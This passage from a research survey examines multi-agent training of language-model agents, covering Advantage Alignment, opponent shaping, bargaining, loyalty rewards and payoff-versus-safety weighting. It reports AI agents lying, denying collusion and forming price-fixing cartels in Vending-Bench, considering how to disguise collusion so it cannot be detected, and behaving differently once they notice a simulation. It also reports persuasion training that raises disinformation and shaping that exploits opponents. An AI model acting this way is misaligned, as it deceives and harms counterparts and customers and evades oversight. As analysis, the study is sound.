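In the version that Piche and colleagues use, the credit for the agent's action in round t is

$$C_t = A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k$$

A_t is the agent's advantage, or how much better its return from round t onwards was than expected, and B_t is the opponent's advantage in the same round. The sum adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with the discount factor γ, which is below 1, giving recent rounds more weight. β sets the strength of the extra term, and setting it to 0 gives payoff-only training.

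The extra term makes the agent help its opponent if recent rounds went well for the agent, and withhold help or retaliate if they went badly. To see why, suppose the opponent did something in round 3 that benefited the agent. The agent would benefit further if the opponent did this more often. By assumption, the opponent will do so if the action leads to a higher return for the opponent, and the agent can raise that return by treating the opponent well in later rounds.

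Training on summed payoffs would give each action a credit of A_t + B_t, so the opponent's advantage would always have a weight of 1. In Advantage Alignment, the weight depends on what has happened so far and can be negative.

For example, suppose an agent and an opponent play two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In the second round, the opponent cooperates and the agent cooperates half the time. If the agent cooperates, both get 3. If it defects, it gets 5 and the opponent gets 0. The average payoffs are therefore 4 for the agent and 1.5 for the opponent, and each player's advantage is its payoff minus its average. Suppose the first round went either 2 points better or 2 points worse than expected for the agent. If it went better and the agent now cooperates, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 × (0.9 × 2), or about 1.2.

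| First round | Agent's second action | Agent's advantage | Opponent's advantage | Extra term | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 better** | Cooperate | −1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| **2 better** | Defect | 1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| **2 worse** | Cooperate | −1 | 1.5 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| **2 worse** | Defect | 1 | −1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Training on payoff alone would make defection more likely whether the first round went well or badly. With the extra term, cooperation becomes more likely after a good first round and defection more likely after a bad one, which is close to tit-for-tat.

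The right value of β depends on the scale of the payoffs, because the extra term multiplies two advantages. Piche and colleagues divide the payoffs in this game by 5. In the example, that would shrink the agent's own advantage to 0.2 and the extra term to 0.05, which is too small to make cooperation more likely after a good round. But their games last ten rounds, so the sum of earlier advantages can be larger.

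Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA and *LOQA* contain terms of nearly the same form. They also prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not move agents away from one they have already reached. This helps when the equilibrium is a good one, such as two tit-for-tat players in a long game, but it also means that the term does not move agents out of constant defection if they settle there first.

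Duque and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train small neural networks, which learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. The method also worked with more than two players, in a game where seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if too few are left. In a test where two of the seven were exploiters, its agents scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and no other method scored above 0.94. But the test used the best of ten training runs, so it does not show how reliably the training works.

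### Changes for language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and needed a way to estimate advantages in long conversations. In ordinary GRPO, every attempt in a group starts from the same prompt. But in a ten-round game, the prompt at each turn contains everything that has happened so far, so different games soon have different prompts, and sampling several replies at every turn would take too much compute.

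They therefore play a group of complete games with the same random seed, which fixes chance events such as the hands in Trust-and-Split. For each round, they compare the agent's return from that round onwards with the average of the other games in the group. Without shared seeds, luck could outweigh the effect of the agent's choices. Two greedy players play the same way and split the coins equally, but one that holds the winning hand in seven of the ten rounds gets 365 points, while one that holds it in three gets 185. Using the return from each round onwards also counts the retaliation that follows a defection against that defection, which SEPO's printed algorithm does not do.

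The other addition is the buffer of earlier versions that serve as opponents. Piche and colleagues train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, so each stored version takes up little space.

### Results

The table shows average payoffs per round over eight training runs, with the Advantage Alignment agent's payoff first. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were trained on summed payoffs and the greedy agents on their own payoff. In Split No-Comm, the game of dividing items without messages, both types of opponent are simple hand-written players.

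| Opponent | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| **A copy of itself** | 41.6, 41.6 | 109.8, 109.8 |
| **Cooperator** | 44.9, 37.1 | 134.0, 102.7 |
| **Greedy agent** | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |

When paired with copies of themselves, the agents got 83% of the highest possible joint payoff in Trust-and-Split and 86% in Split No-Comm. Against greedy agents in Trust-and-Split, they scored 1.3 points below the 27.5 that a greedy agent can guarantee itself, while the cooperators scored 10 points below it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperate, and lost only the first round to agents that always defect.

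A small loss to greedy agents is worth accepting if enough partners reciprocate. Suppose a share s of the agents in Trust-and-Split come from Advantage Alignment and the rest are greedy. The averages in the table imply that an Advantage Alignment agent would earn 26.2 + 15.4s and a greedy agent 27.5 + 2.5s, so the Advantage Alignment agent would earn more if s is above about 10%. This assumes that agents from different training runs cooperate as well as copies do. Piche and colleagues did not test this, because they paired each agent only with opponents from the run with the same number.

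The agents also exploited unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, the agent earned 6.5 points more than the 127.5 each side would have received under full cooperation, while its partner earned nearly 25 fewer. In Trust-and-Split, the agent earned 44.9 and the cooperator 37.1, and both would have earned more under full cooperation. Reciprocity protects an agent from being exploited, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid exploiting a partner who never retaliates.

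When Piche and colleagues trained exploiters against these agents, the exploiters learned to cooperate. This is encouraging, but each exploiter trained for only about 12 hours on one processor, compared with 48 hours for the agent it was attacking.

As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter could do slightly better by defecting in the last round. Against an honest partner in Trust-and-Split, this would add an average of 2.5 points to the exploiter's total of 500 and reduce the partner's total by 25. An exploiter trained for its own payoff has little incentive to learn to do this, even though the partner would lose much more than the exploiter gained.

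Instructions alone did not produce these results. Piche and colleagues told the untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game. The model played tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to cooperate robustly in the other two games.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the average payoffs in self-play over three runs:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
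|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **No buffer of earlier agents** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **No shared random seeds** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **No extra term (β = 0)** | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the extra term mattered in all three games. The buffer was essential in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without it became greedy, but it did not raise the average in Trust-and-Split. The shared seeds mattered in Trust-and-Split, where training without them made almost no progress. They make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma because it has no chance events.

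### Where the method fails

Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which affects the averages above. If those two agents earned 27.5 with their own copies in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46. The greedy runs also make the method look slightly more robust than it is, because greedy agents lose nothing to one another. Without those runs, the average against greedy agents would be about 25.8 instead of 26.2. The greedy runs may also account for some of the exploitation of cooperators.

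Piche and colleagues trace the bad runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate its text and those used in the training update. This made the updates unreliable, and the model stopped following the required format. When they applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work on it, but so far it has succeeded only on Qwen2.5.

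The strength of the extra term, β, also needs tuning for each game. Piche and colleagues used 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too low, the agents become greedy. If it is too high, they can learn to do badly on purpose, because two negative advantages multiply to give a positive extra term.

Finally, the training algorithm needs the opponent's advantages, and therefore its payoffs. Researchers know these in self-play because they control both sides. A company training a buying agent against another company's seller would not know the seller's costs, so it would have to estimate the seller's payoffs. Once trained, the agent needs only the information an ordinary player would have.

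Agents can also learn to cooperate without the extra term. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a diverse set of opponents. The agents learned to identify their opponent during a game and adapt to it. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which one player rewards the other just enough to keep it cooperating and takes most of the gains. Because each agent could extort the other, they ended up cooperating. Piche and colleagues' buffer did not lead to cooperation when β was 0, perhaps because earlier versions of a greedy agent are not diverse enough.

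### Shaping an opponent in order to exploit it

Mutual pressure can lead to cooperation, but an agent that shapes an ordinary learner faces no such pressure. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained language models to influence how an opponent learns. Their method, ShapeLLM, divides training into trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds of a simple game. The opponent updates its weights after every episode to raise its own payoff. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all five episodes. It also sees a running count of how often each outcome has occurred, so it can tell how the opponent is changing. The shaper can therefore learn to give up payoff early if this makes the opponent easier to exploit later.

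Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The table gives average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper reduced its cooperation early in training, held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By the end, the shaper almost always defected while the opponent still cooperated. The opponent could have earned ten times as much by always defecting, but a learner that rarely tries defecting may not discover this. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode, but this alone did not allow it to exploit its opponent.

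These results show that an exploiter can create a weakness in an agent that is still learning, a risk that tests on frozen agents miss. The risk applies to any agent whose developers keep training it on its own past negotiations. Piche and colleagues trained exploiters only against frozen agents, and Garcia Segura and colleagues used only ordinary learners as opponents, so neither study shows whether reciprocal agents would resist shaping if they continued to learn. The ShapeLLM agents also chose between only two actions and could not exchange messages.

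Shaping can also help the opponent. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but each is safer hunting hare. Ordinary learners averaged a reward of 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent each averaged 3.96. In a modified prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper the highest reward for mutual cooperation, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate. Whether shaping helps or exploits an opponent therefore depends on what the shaper gains from each.

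### When there are several fair agreements

Reciprocity depends on both sides recognising cooperation. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies bargaining problems, in which several agreements are reasonable and each side prefers a different one. In one of its games, both players get 0 unless they choose the same option. If both choose option B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1, while if both choose option S, each gets 2.

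Option B has the higher total, and option S is better for the player who gets less. Tossing a coin between them gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product and are therefore the Nash bargaining solution. Two developers could in good faith train their agents to follow different ones of these principles, and the agents would then fail to agree.

Stastny and colleagues found that LOLA agents from separate training runs cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma but often ended up with nothing in a bargaining game. The bargaining failed because each pair that trained together reached an efficient agreement, but different pairs settled on different ones. Good results between agents that trained together are therefore weak evidence that an agent will cooperate with agents it has not trained with.

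Retaliation can make matters worse when an agent mistakes a different idea of fairness for defection. In a coin-collecting game that Stastny and colleagues designed, reciprocal agents punished opponents who were following another fair principle. They propose giving the agent a set of acceptable principles and having it punish only behaviour that fits none of them. If the opponent's behaviour fits one, the agent chooses again from its set, possibly at random. In the bargaining game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common.

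This flexibility makes the agents easier to exploit. If one agent accepts two principles and the other accepts only the one that suits it better, they will always settle on the second agent's choice. A developer who expects their agent to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to train an inflexible one.

Inflexibility helps an agent only when its partner is flexible. Suppose two agents can make either of two agreements, each of which gives one side a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 1, and both get 0 if they make no deal. Flexible agents accept either agreement, and two of them toss a coin to choose, so each averages 2. An insister accepts only the agreement that gives it 3, so it gets 3 with a flexible partner, but two insisters never agree and both get 0.

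| | Other is flexible | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is flexible** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent insists** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a share f of opponents is flexible, a flexible agent averages 2f + (1 − f), or 1 + f, and an insister averages 3f. Insisting therefore has the higher average payoff when more than half of opponents are flexible. If most agents are flexible, training on payoff alone would favour insisting until half of them insist. Everyone would then average 1.5, instead of the 2 they would average if all were flexible, and a quarter of negotiations would fail.

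Which agent is safer depends on which of the two measures of exploitability is used. The flexible agent has the better worst-case payoff, because it always gets at least 1 against these two kinds of opponent, while the insister may get 0. The insister does better on exploit-pool advantage. If a fair payoff is 2 and the pool consists of insisters, they get 1 more than the fair payoff against the flexible agent, but 2 less against another insister.

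An agent could also accept the worse agreement only some of the time. If it accepts with probability 0.6, an opponent that always insists averages 1.8, less than the 2 it would get by agreeing to toss a coin. An opponent that knows this and can change its approach has no reason to insist. But an opponent trained to regard only one agreement as fair will keep insisting, and 40% of the negotiations will fail. The agent then averages 0.6 and its opponent 1.8, instead of the 1 and 3 they would get if the agent always accepted.

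## Weighing payoff against safety

How much payoff an agent should give up for safety depends on whether the harm would otherwise fall on its principal (the person or company it acts for), its counterparts or third parties.

A change to an agent can reduce one of these harms and increase another. In the Vending-Bench simulation, a language model runs a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 with earlier Claude models, several of which had lied to suppliers or customers. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, and less price-fixing. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic, which makes both models, likewise found Opus 4.8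 somewhat less robust in several settings, including against instructions hidden in the text it reads, although added safeguards closed the gap in practice.

Opus 4.8 was therefore safer for the people it dealt with and less safe for its principal. Anyone giving it a single safety score would have to decide how many dollars lost to fraud are as bad as one lie.

The principal's losses are the easiest to weigh because they are in the same units as the payoff. Suppose a share q of opponents are exploiters, who know the agent's habits and play a best response, while the others play as the agent expects. In a zero-sum game, this is the setting of the restricted Nash response, with p = 1 − q. The agent should therefore maximise its gain minus λ times its exploitability, where λ = q/(1 − q), the odds of meeting an exploiter. If one opponent in five is an exploiter, λ is 0.25. A principal who could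 not survive a large loss might choose a higher λ.

Harms to counterparts and third parties cannot be converted into the principal's payoff in this way, because the principal does not bear them. Choosing a weight for those harms means judging how much other people's losses matter.

### Fixed weights

The rock-paper-scissors curve shows what a fixed weight does. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, each unit of exploitability raises the gain by 0.5 until exploitability reaches 1/3, and by 0.125 after that. The agent should accept more exploitability as long as this rate is above λ:

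| Penalty weight λ | Best policy | Exploitability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Above 0.5** | Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| **Between 0.125 and 0.5** | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| **Below 0.125** | Always paper | 1 | 0.25 |

Raising λ from 0.15 to 0.45 makes no difference, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 eliminates both the agent's exploitability and its gain. Lowering it from 0.13 to 0.12 triples exploitability. As with restricted Nash responses, no weight reliably produces an exploitability of 0.1. The jumps are usually smaller in larger games, but a designer who cannot calculate the curve does not know where they occur.

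The effect of λ also depends on the units of payoff. Suppose λ stays at 0.4. With the original payoffs, the agent plays paper two thirds of the time. If an engineer halves the payoffs in the reward to keep the numbers small, but still calculates exploitability on the old scale, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.0625, and the agent switches to uniform play. If the engineer multiplies the payoffs by four instead, the thresholds rise to 2 and 0.5, and the agent always plays paper.

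Rescaling the payoff and the penalty together would avoid this, but that is easy to forget, especially when the penalty does not look like a payoff, as with the percentage of false statements.

Arumugam and colleagues rescale the payoffs in their games to a common range so that the same weights can work in all of them, but their weight on exploitability still varies from 1.2 to 3.0. Even when payoffs share a range, the payoff gained per unit of exploitability can still differ. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent plays rock 60% of the time instead of 50%, that rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on the first part of the curve. An agent with λ = 0.6 would play uniformly against the 50% opponent but would play paper two thirds of the time against the 60% opponent.

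### Limits

Instead of choosing λ, the designer can choose the largest acceptable cost, d, and adjust λ during training until the agent stays within it. A standard rule is to measure the cost c after each update of the policy and then set

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - d)\right)$$

where η is a small step size. When the cost is over the limit, λ rises and the agent has more reason to reduce it. When the cost is under the limit, λ falls. In this role λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

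Suppose the limit on exploitability is 0.1, η is 0.1, λ starts at 0 and the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. At first the agent always plays paper, and λ rises by 0.09 per update. After two updates λ is 0.18, and the agent switches to playing paper two thirds of the time. Its exploitability is still over the limit, so λ continues to rise by about 0.023 per update and passes 0.5 after 14 more updates. The agent then plays uniformly, λ drops back below 0.5, and the agent returns to playing paper two thirds of the time.

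From then on, the agent alternates between these two policies and uses the more exploitable one about 30% of the time. Averaging the policies over time gives roughly 0.33 rock, 0.43 paper and 0.23 scissors, which is the best policy with an exploitability of 0.1. But each version is either unexploitable or has an exploitability more than three times the limit, so a developer who deploys the last version may get an agent that violates the limit even though the average exploitability in training was on target. Keeping several versions and picking one at random before each game solves the problem, as it does for fictitious play.

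A limit can select any point on the curve, and rescaling the payoffs does not move that point. Rescaling does change how large λ has to become, so the step size may need adjusting. If no policy can meet the limit, λ grows forever and payoff eventually has almost no influence on training.

### Strict priorities

Under a strict priority, the agent first minimises the safety cost and considers payoff only when choosing among equally safe policies. In rock-paper-scissors, it therefore plays uniformly and has a gain of 0, however badly the opponent plays.

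In games with several unexploitable policies, an agent that puts safety strictly before payoff can still profit by choosing among them. In Kuhn poker, the first player's equilibrium policies range from never betting with a king to always betting with one. Suppose the opponent makes the mistake of calling every bet with a jack, the lowest card. An agent that always bets with a king then wins an extra chip whenever it holds the king and the opponent holds the jack. This adds an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand without making the agent any more exploitable.

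Strict priorities work badly when the safety measure is noisy. If two policies have estimated exploitabilities of 0.100 and 0.101, the agent must choose the first, even if the difference is due to chance and the second earns twice as much. Ignoring differences below some tolerance would help, but the designer then has to choose the tolerance, much as they would choose a limit.

### A reward for loyalty

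In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used fixed weights to protect the principal. They trained three small models with GRPO to keep exploitable information private and to resist manipulation when making decisions. For example, a tenant's agent should not reveal the tenant's maximum rent, and a financial adviser should ignore fabricated endorsements.

To measure leakage, a second language model reads the agent's reply and tries to infer the principal's private information, which it has not seen. A judge model compares these guesses with the facts and gives more weight to the more damaging ones. The reward is

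$$R = U - 0.5\,L$$

where U is how well the reply advances the task and L is the leakage, both from 0 to 1. With this weight, a reply that does the task perfectly but reveals everything scores 0.5. It beats a discreet reply with a utility of 0.33 and loses to one with a utility of 0.67.

For decisions, the reward is

$$R = -1 + 1.5\,D + 0.5\,F$$

where D is 1 for the correct decision and 0 otherwise, and F is the share of the agent's stated reasons that trustworthy evidence supports. Huang and colleagues want correct decisions to come first. For a single reply, they do: a correct decision scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most −0.5.

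The priority disappears when the rewards are averaged over many replies, because one percentage point of accuracy is then worth three points of evidence support. Huang and colleagues' results include an example. When prompted to reason about loyalty, the untrained Qwen3-4B model decided correctly 73.2% of the time, with an evidence score of 68.6%. After training, without that prompt, it decided correctly 65.7% of the time, with an evidence score of 90.6%. The average reward was 0.44 in both cases.

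Training improved task performance as well as loyalty. The figures are percentages before and after training, with the trained results averaged over three runs:

| Model | Task utility | Leakage | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 52.5 → 59.5 | 57.7 → 19.0 | 53.7 → 65.7 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 58.1 → 62.8 | 37.0 → 5.6 | 58.6 → 71.3 |
| **Marin-8B** | 51.5 → 62.5 | 56.6 → 13.0 | 51.6 → 80.5 |

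Practising the task during training may have raised utility even if the leakage penalty held it back, so utility might have risen further with λ = 0. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced leakage but made Qwen worse at resisting manipulation. Training on leakage alone gave a higher leakage reward (0.62) than training on both goals (0.50).

Models with the same combined reward can behave very differently. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen with an earlier method, and the trained model's reward for protecting information was 0.24, the same as the untrained model's. The training had reduced leakage from 57.7% to 29.2%, but it had also reduced task utility from 52.5% to 38.7%.

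The opponent in training was fixed and judged one reply at a time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced this opponent, the Qwen and Llama models kept over 80% of their reduction in leakage. An exploiter trained against these agents and allowed to ask several questions might still learn more.

An agent could also protect its principal by lying to the counterpart. Huang and colleagues checked samples of 500 replies per model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. They treat the law and the welfare of third parties as hard constraints, but the reward does not include them. Instead, the benchmark leaves out cases where the law would require the agent to disclose something, such as an earlier visa refusal, so the results do not show whether a loyal agent would disclose it.

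### When customers and voters choose the winner

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied harms that were not part of the training signal. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies who chose between them. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Both methods make messages like the winners more likely, though neither is GRPO.

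GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages from each model for harmful content. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same run. The gain is how far the trained model exceeded an even split with the untrained one, in percentage points, and the last two columns give the percentage of messages flagged.

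| Task and harm | Model and method | Gain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, misrepresentation** | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| **Elections, disinformation** | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70 | 6.97 |
| **Social media, disinformation** | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
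| | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The evidence is weakest for sales. The 14.0% rise in misleading pitches is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama model's pitches in three separate checks, so the rise could be noise in the checking. Qwen's pitches became misleading more often but hardly sold any better.

The abstract's election figures also combine results from two models. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric are from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. The social media figures all come from Qwen, which gained 7.5 points in engagement while disinformation nearly tripled and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became 16.3% more common. But in Llama's posts, disinformation fell by more than a quarter while engagement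 rose.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often, and both populism and misrepresentation rose by almost a fifth on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. How much harm the training causes therefore depends on how the researchers describe the audience.

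Real people, like the simulated customers, tended to prefer the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the sales gain but does not show that false claims caused it. Real customers can also return a product, leave a bad review or look up a claim, none of which the simulation allowed, so El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real people might reduce the harm. They compare the trained models only with untrained ones, so fine-tuning rather than competition may account for part of the increase in harm. A comparison with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two effects.

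### Stronger agents and weaker counterparts

An agent can gain an advantage over its counterpart by being more capable, as well as through training. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 language models. In groups of up to ten, the models divided items, negotiated treaties and decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable models increased the total value that the players gained together, but they also took more from weaker players. Replacing an agent with a stronger one is therefore not always a Pareto improvement, since it can leave some players worse off.

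According to Zhang and colleagues, the shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of current frontier models. Gaps in capability affected treaty negotiations less than the other two games, and giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve their results. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that stronger models consistently earned more at the expense of weaker ones.

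In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found that a model's provider predicted who would gain from whom in simulated supply-chain negotiations more reliably than its capability ranking did. The prompt's instruction about how patient to be accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. The company that deploys an agent can change this instruction without further training, so it can shift the balance between the two sides even if the developer carefully weighed the counterpart's interests in training.

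Patience can also reduce payoffs. The agents in Liang and Xu's study reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on the penalty for waiting.

### Agents told to maximise profit

Vending-Bench shows how released models behave when their goal is profit. In its Arena version, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude organised a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

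These results suggest that bad behaviour increases payoff, but others do not fit that pattern. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, yet it finished last. Opus 4.8 sometimes agreed to the proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

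Opus 4.8's low profits are not clear evidence that honesty lowers profits, because the model had faults unrelated to honesty. It often left its machine nearly empty, charged well above its competitors and rewrote the same strategy notes about 100 times per run. It did much better with a lower reasoning setting, which Andon Labs think helped it remember more of what had happened.

The comparisons use finished models whose training differed in many ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of training for payoff. The models often noticed that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were not real, while Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it expected the simulation to punish it. Either model might behave differently with real customers.

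### When payoff and safety do not conflict

Payoff and safety conflict only if the agent is already on the curve, where no other policy improves one without worsening the other. Most language models are probably far from it. Huang and colleagues' untrained models could improve at their tasks and leak less at the same time, and Opus 4.8 could have earned more by not sending money to scammers. For such agents, more training or a better safety test is likely to help more than choosing λ carefully.

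Being hard to exploit also raises an agent's payoff if enough of the opponents it meets in real use are exploiters. An agent that looks too cautious in tests against friendly opponents may therefore get the highest payoff once it is in use.

Treating counterparts well is profitable when they can discover mistreatment and respond. Suppose a false claim adds $5 to the profit from a sale, but a customer who discovers it takes away future business worth $50. Honesty is more profitable if customers discover more than one false claim in ten. In a one-off sale to a customer who cannot check, lying is always more profitable. The simulated customers in El and Zou's study were in this position.

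### Payoff first, with outside rules

One view is that an agent should do the best it can for its principal and leave the protection of others to the law. This is how people expect a lawyer or an estate agent to behave. A buyer wants their agent to bargain for them, and may object if its developer has quietly decided to give some of the savings to the seller. Laws also apply to every company, whereas a company that trains its own agent to be generous may lose business to one that does not. Many of these laws already exist, such as Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices whether or not an AI system carries them out.

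The weakness of this view is that it depends on enforcement. If a false claim earns $5 and the authorities catch one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $500 to make lying unprofitable. El and Zou point out that deception usually harms the public, while companies pay only when a court finds them liable. The developer must also include expected fines in the training reward, because an agent cannot learn from penalties it never receives. Even then, an agent that maximises payoff could do equally well by making its lies harder to detect. Fable 5 considered presenting a price-fixing agreement as "market stabilization" so that it could deny the collusion. It refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculate that its limits depend on how easily others could detect an offence rather than on how much harm the offence does.

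Developers can impose their own rules. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election messages, OpenAI's system blocked the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. Rules against deception or collusion would not stop a strong negotiator from honestly taking $19 of a $20 gain when bargaining with a weak one.

### Safety as a constraint

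Another view is that payoff should matter only among policies that keep harm within fixed limits. Under a penalty weight, a large enough profit can justify any amount of deception. A limit rules this out and is easier for outsiders to discuss and check. A regulator or customer can understand a rule that at most one sales pitch in a thousand may contain a false claim, but few people could say whether a penalty weight of λ = 2.4 is too low. Each harm can also have its own limit, so an agent cannot make up for more lying by leaking less of its principal's information.

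This approach makes most sense for harms to counterparts and third parties. The principal's own losses can reasonably be weighted by the odds of meeting an exploiter, and a strict limit on them could force the agent to give up large gains to avoid small risks.

A limit on harm is only as reliable as the measurement of that harm. If El and Zou had set a limit of 2% on misrepresentation, the untrained Llama model would have passed one of GPT-4o's three checks and failed the other two. An agent that trains against such a check may also learn to write false claims that the checker misses. If the limit applies to an average, an agent could stay under 1% overall while directing all its false claims at the customers least able to recognise them. Separate limits for vulnerable groups would help if the developer can identify those groups. An agent also has no incentive to reduce harm below the limit,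 even when doing so would barely lower its payoff. Combining the limit with a small penalty weight on harm would provide one.

### Joint welfare as the goal

Developers could train agents to increase everyone's payoff instead of limiting harm to the other side. The best argument for this comes from social dilemmas. In Piche and colleagues' coin-splitting game, pairs of agents trained on the sum of their payoffs earned over 80% more than pairs trained for their own payoff. If most companies used such agents, most principals would be better off. Training for the total payoff would also make good use of more capable models. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger agents both create more value and take more from weaker players. An agent rewarded for the total would still be rewarded for creating value, but not for taking it from others.

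Greedy agents can exploit cooperative ones. Training agents to reciprocate avoids most of the resulting losses but lowers the joint payoff somewhat.

The sum of payoffs also does not reflect how the players divide them. If a buyer has 50 dollars to spend and the seller's cost is 30, every price in between gives a total gain of 20 dollars. An agent trained only on the sum has no reason to prefer a price of 40 to one of 49. Multiplying the two gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does, gives 100 at a price of 40 and only 19 at a price of 49, so it favours the even split. Both objectives, like Advantage Alignment, require the developer to know the other side's payoffs.

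The most serious problem is deciding whose welfare counts. Two sellers that fix prices increase their joint payoff, so training them on the sum of their payoffs would encourage them to form a cartel. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after agreeing to collude. To prevent this, the sum would have to include the losses of customers who pay the higher prices or stop buying.
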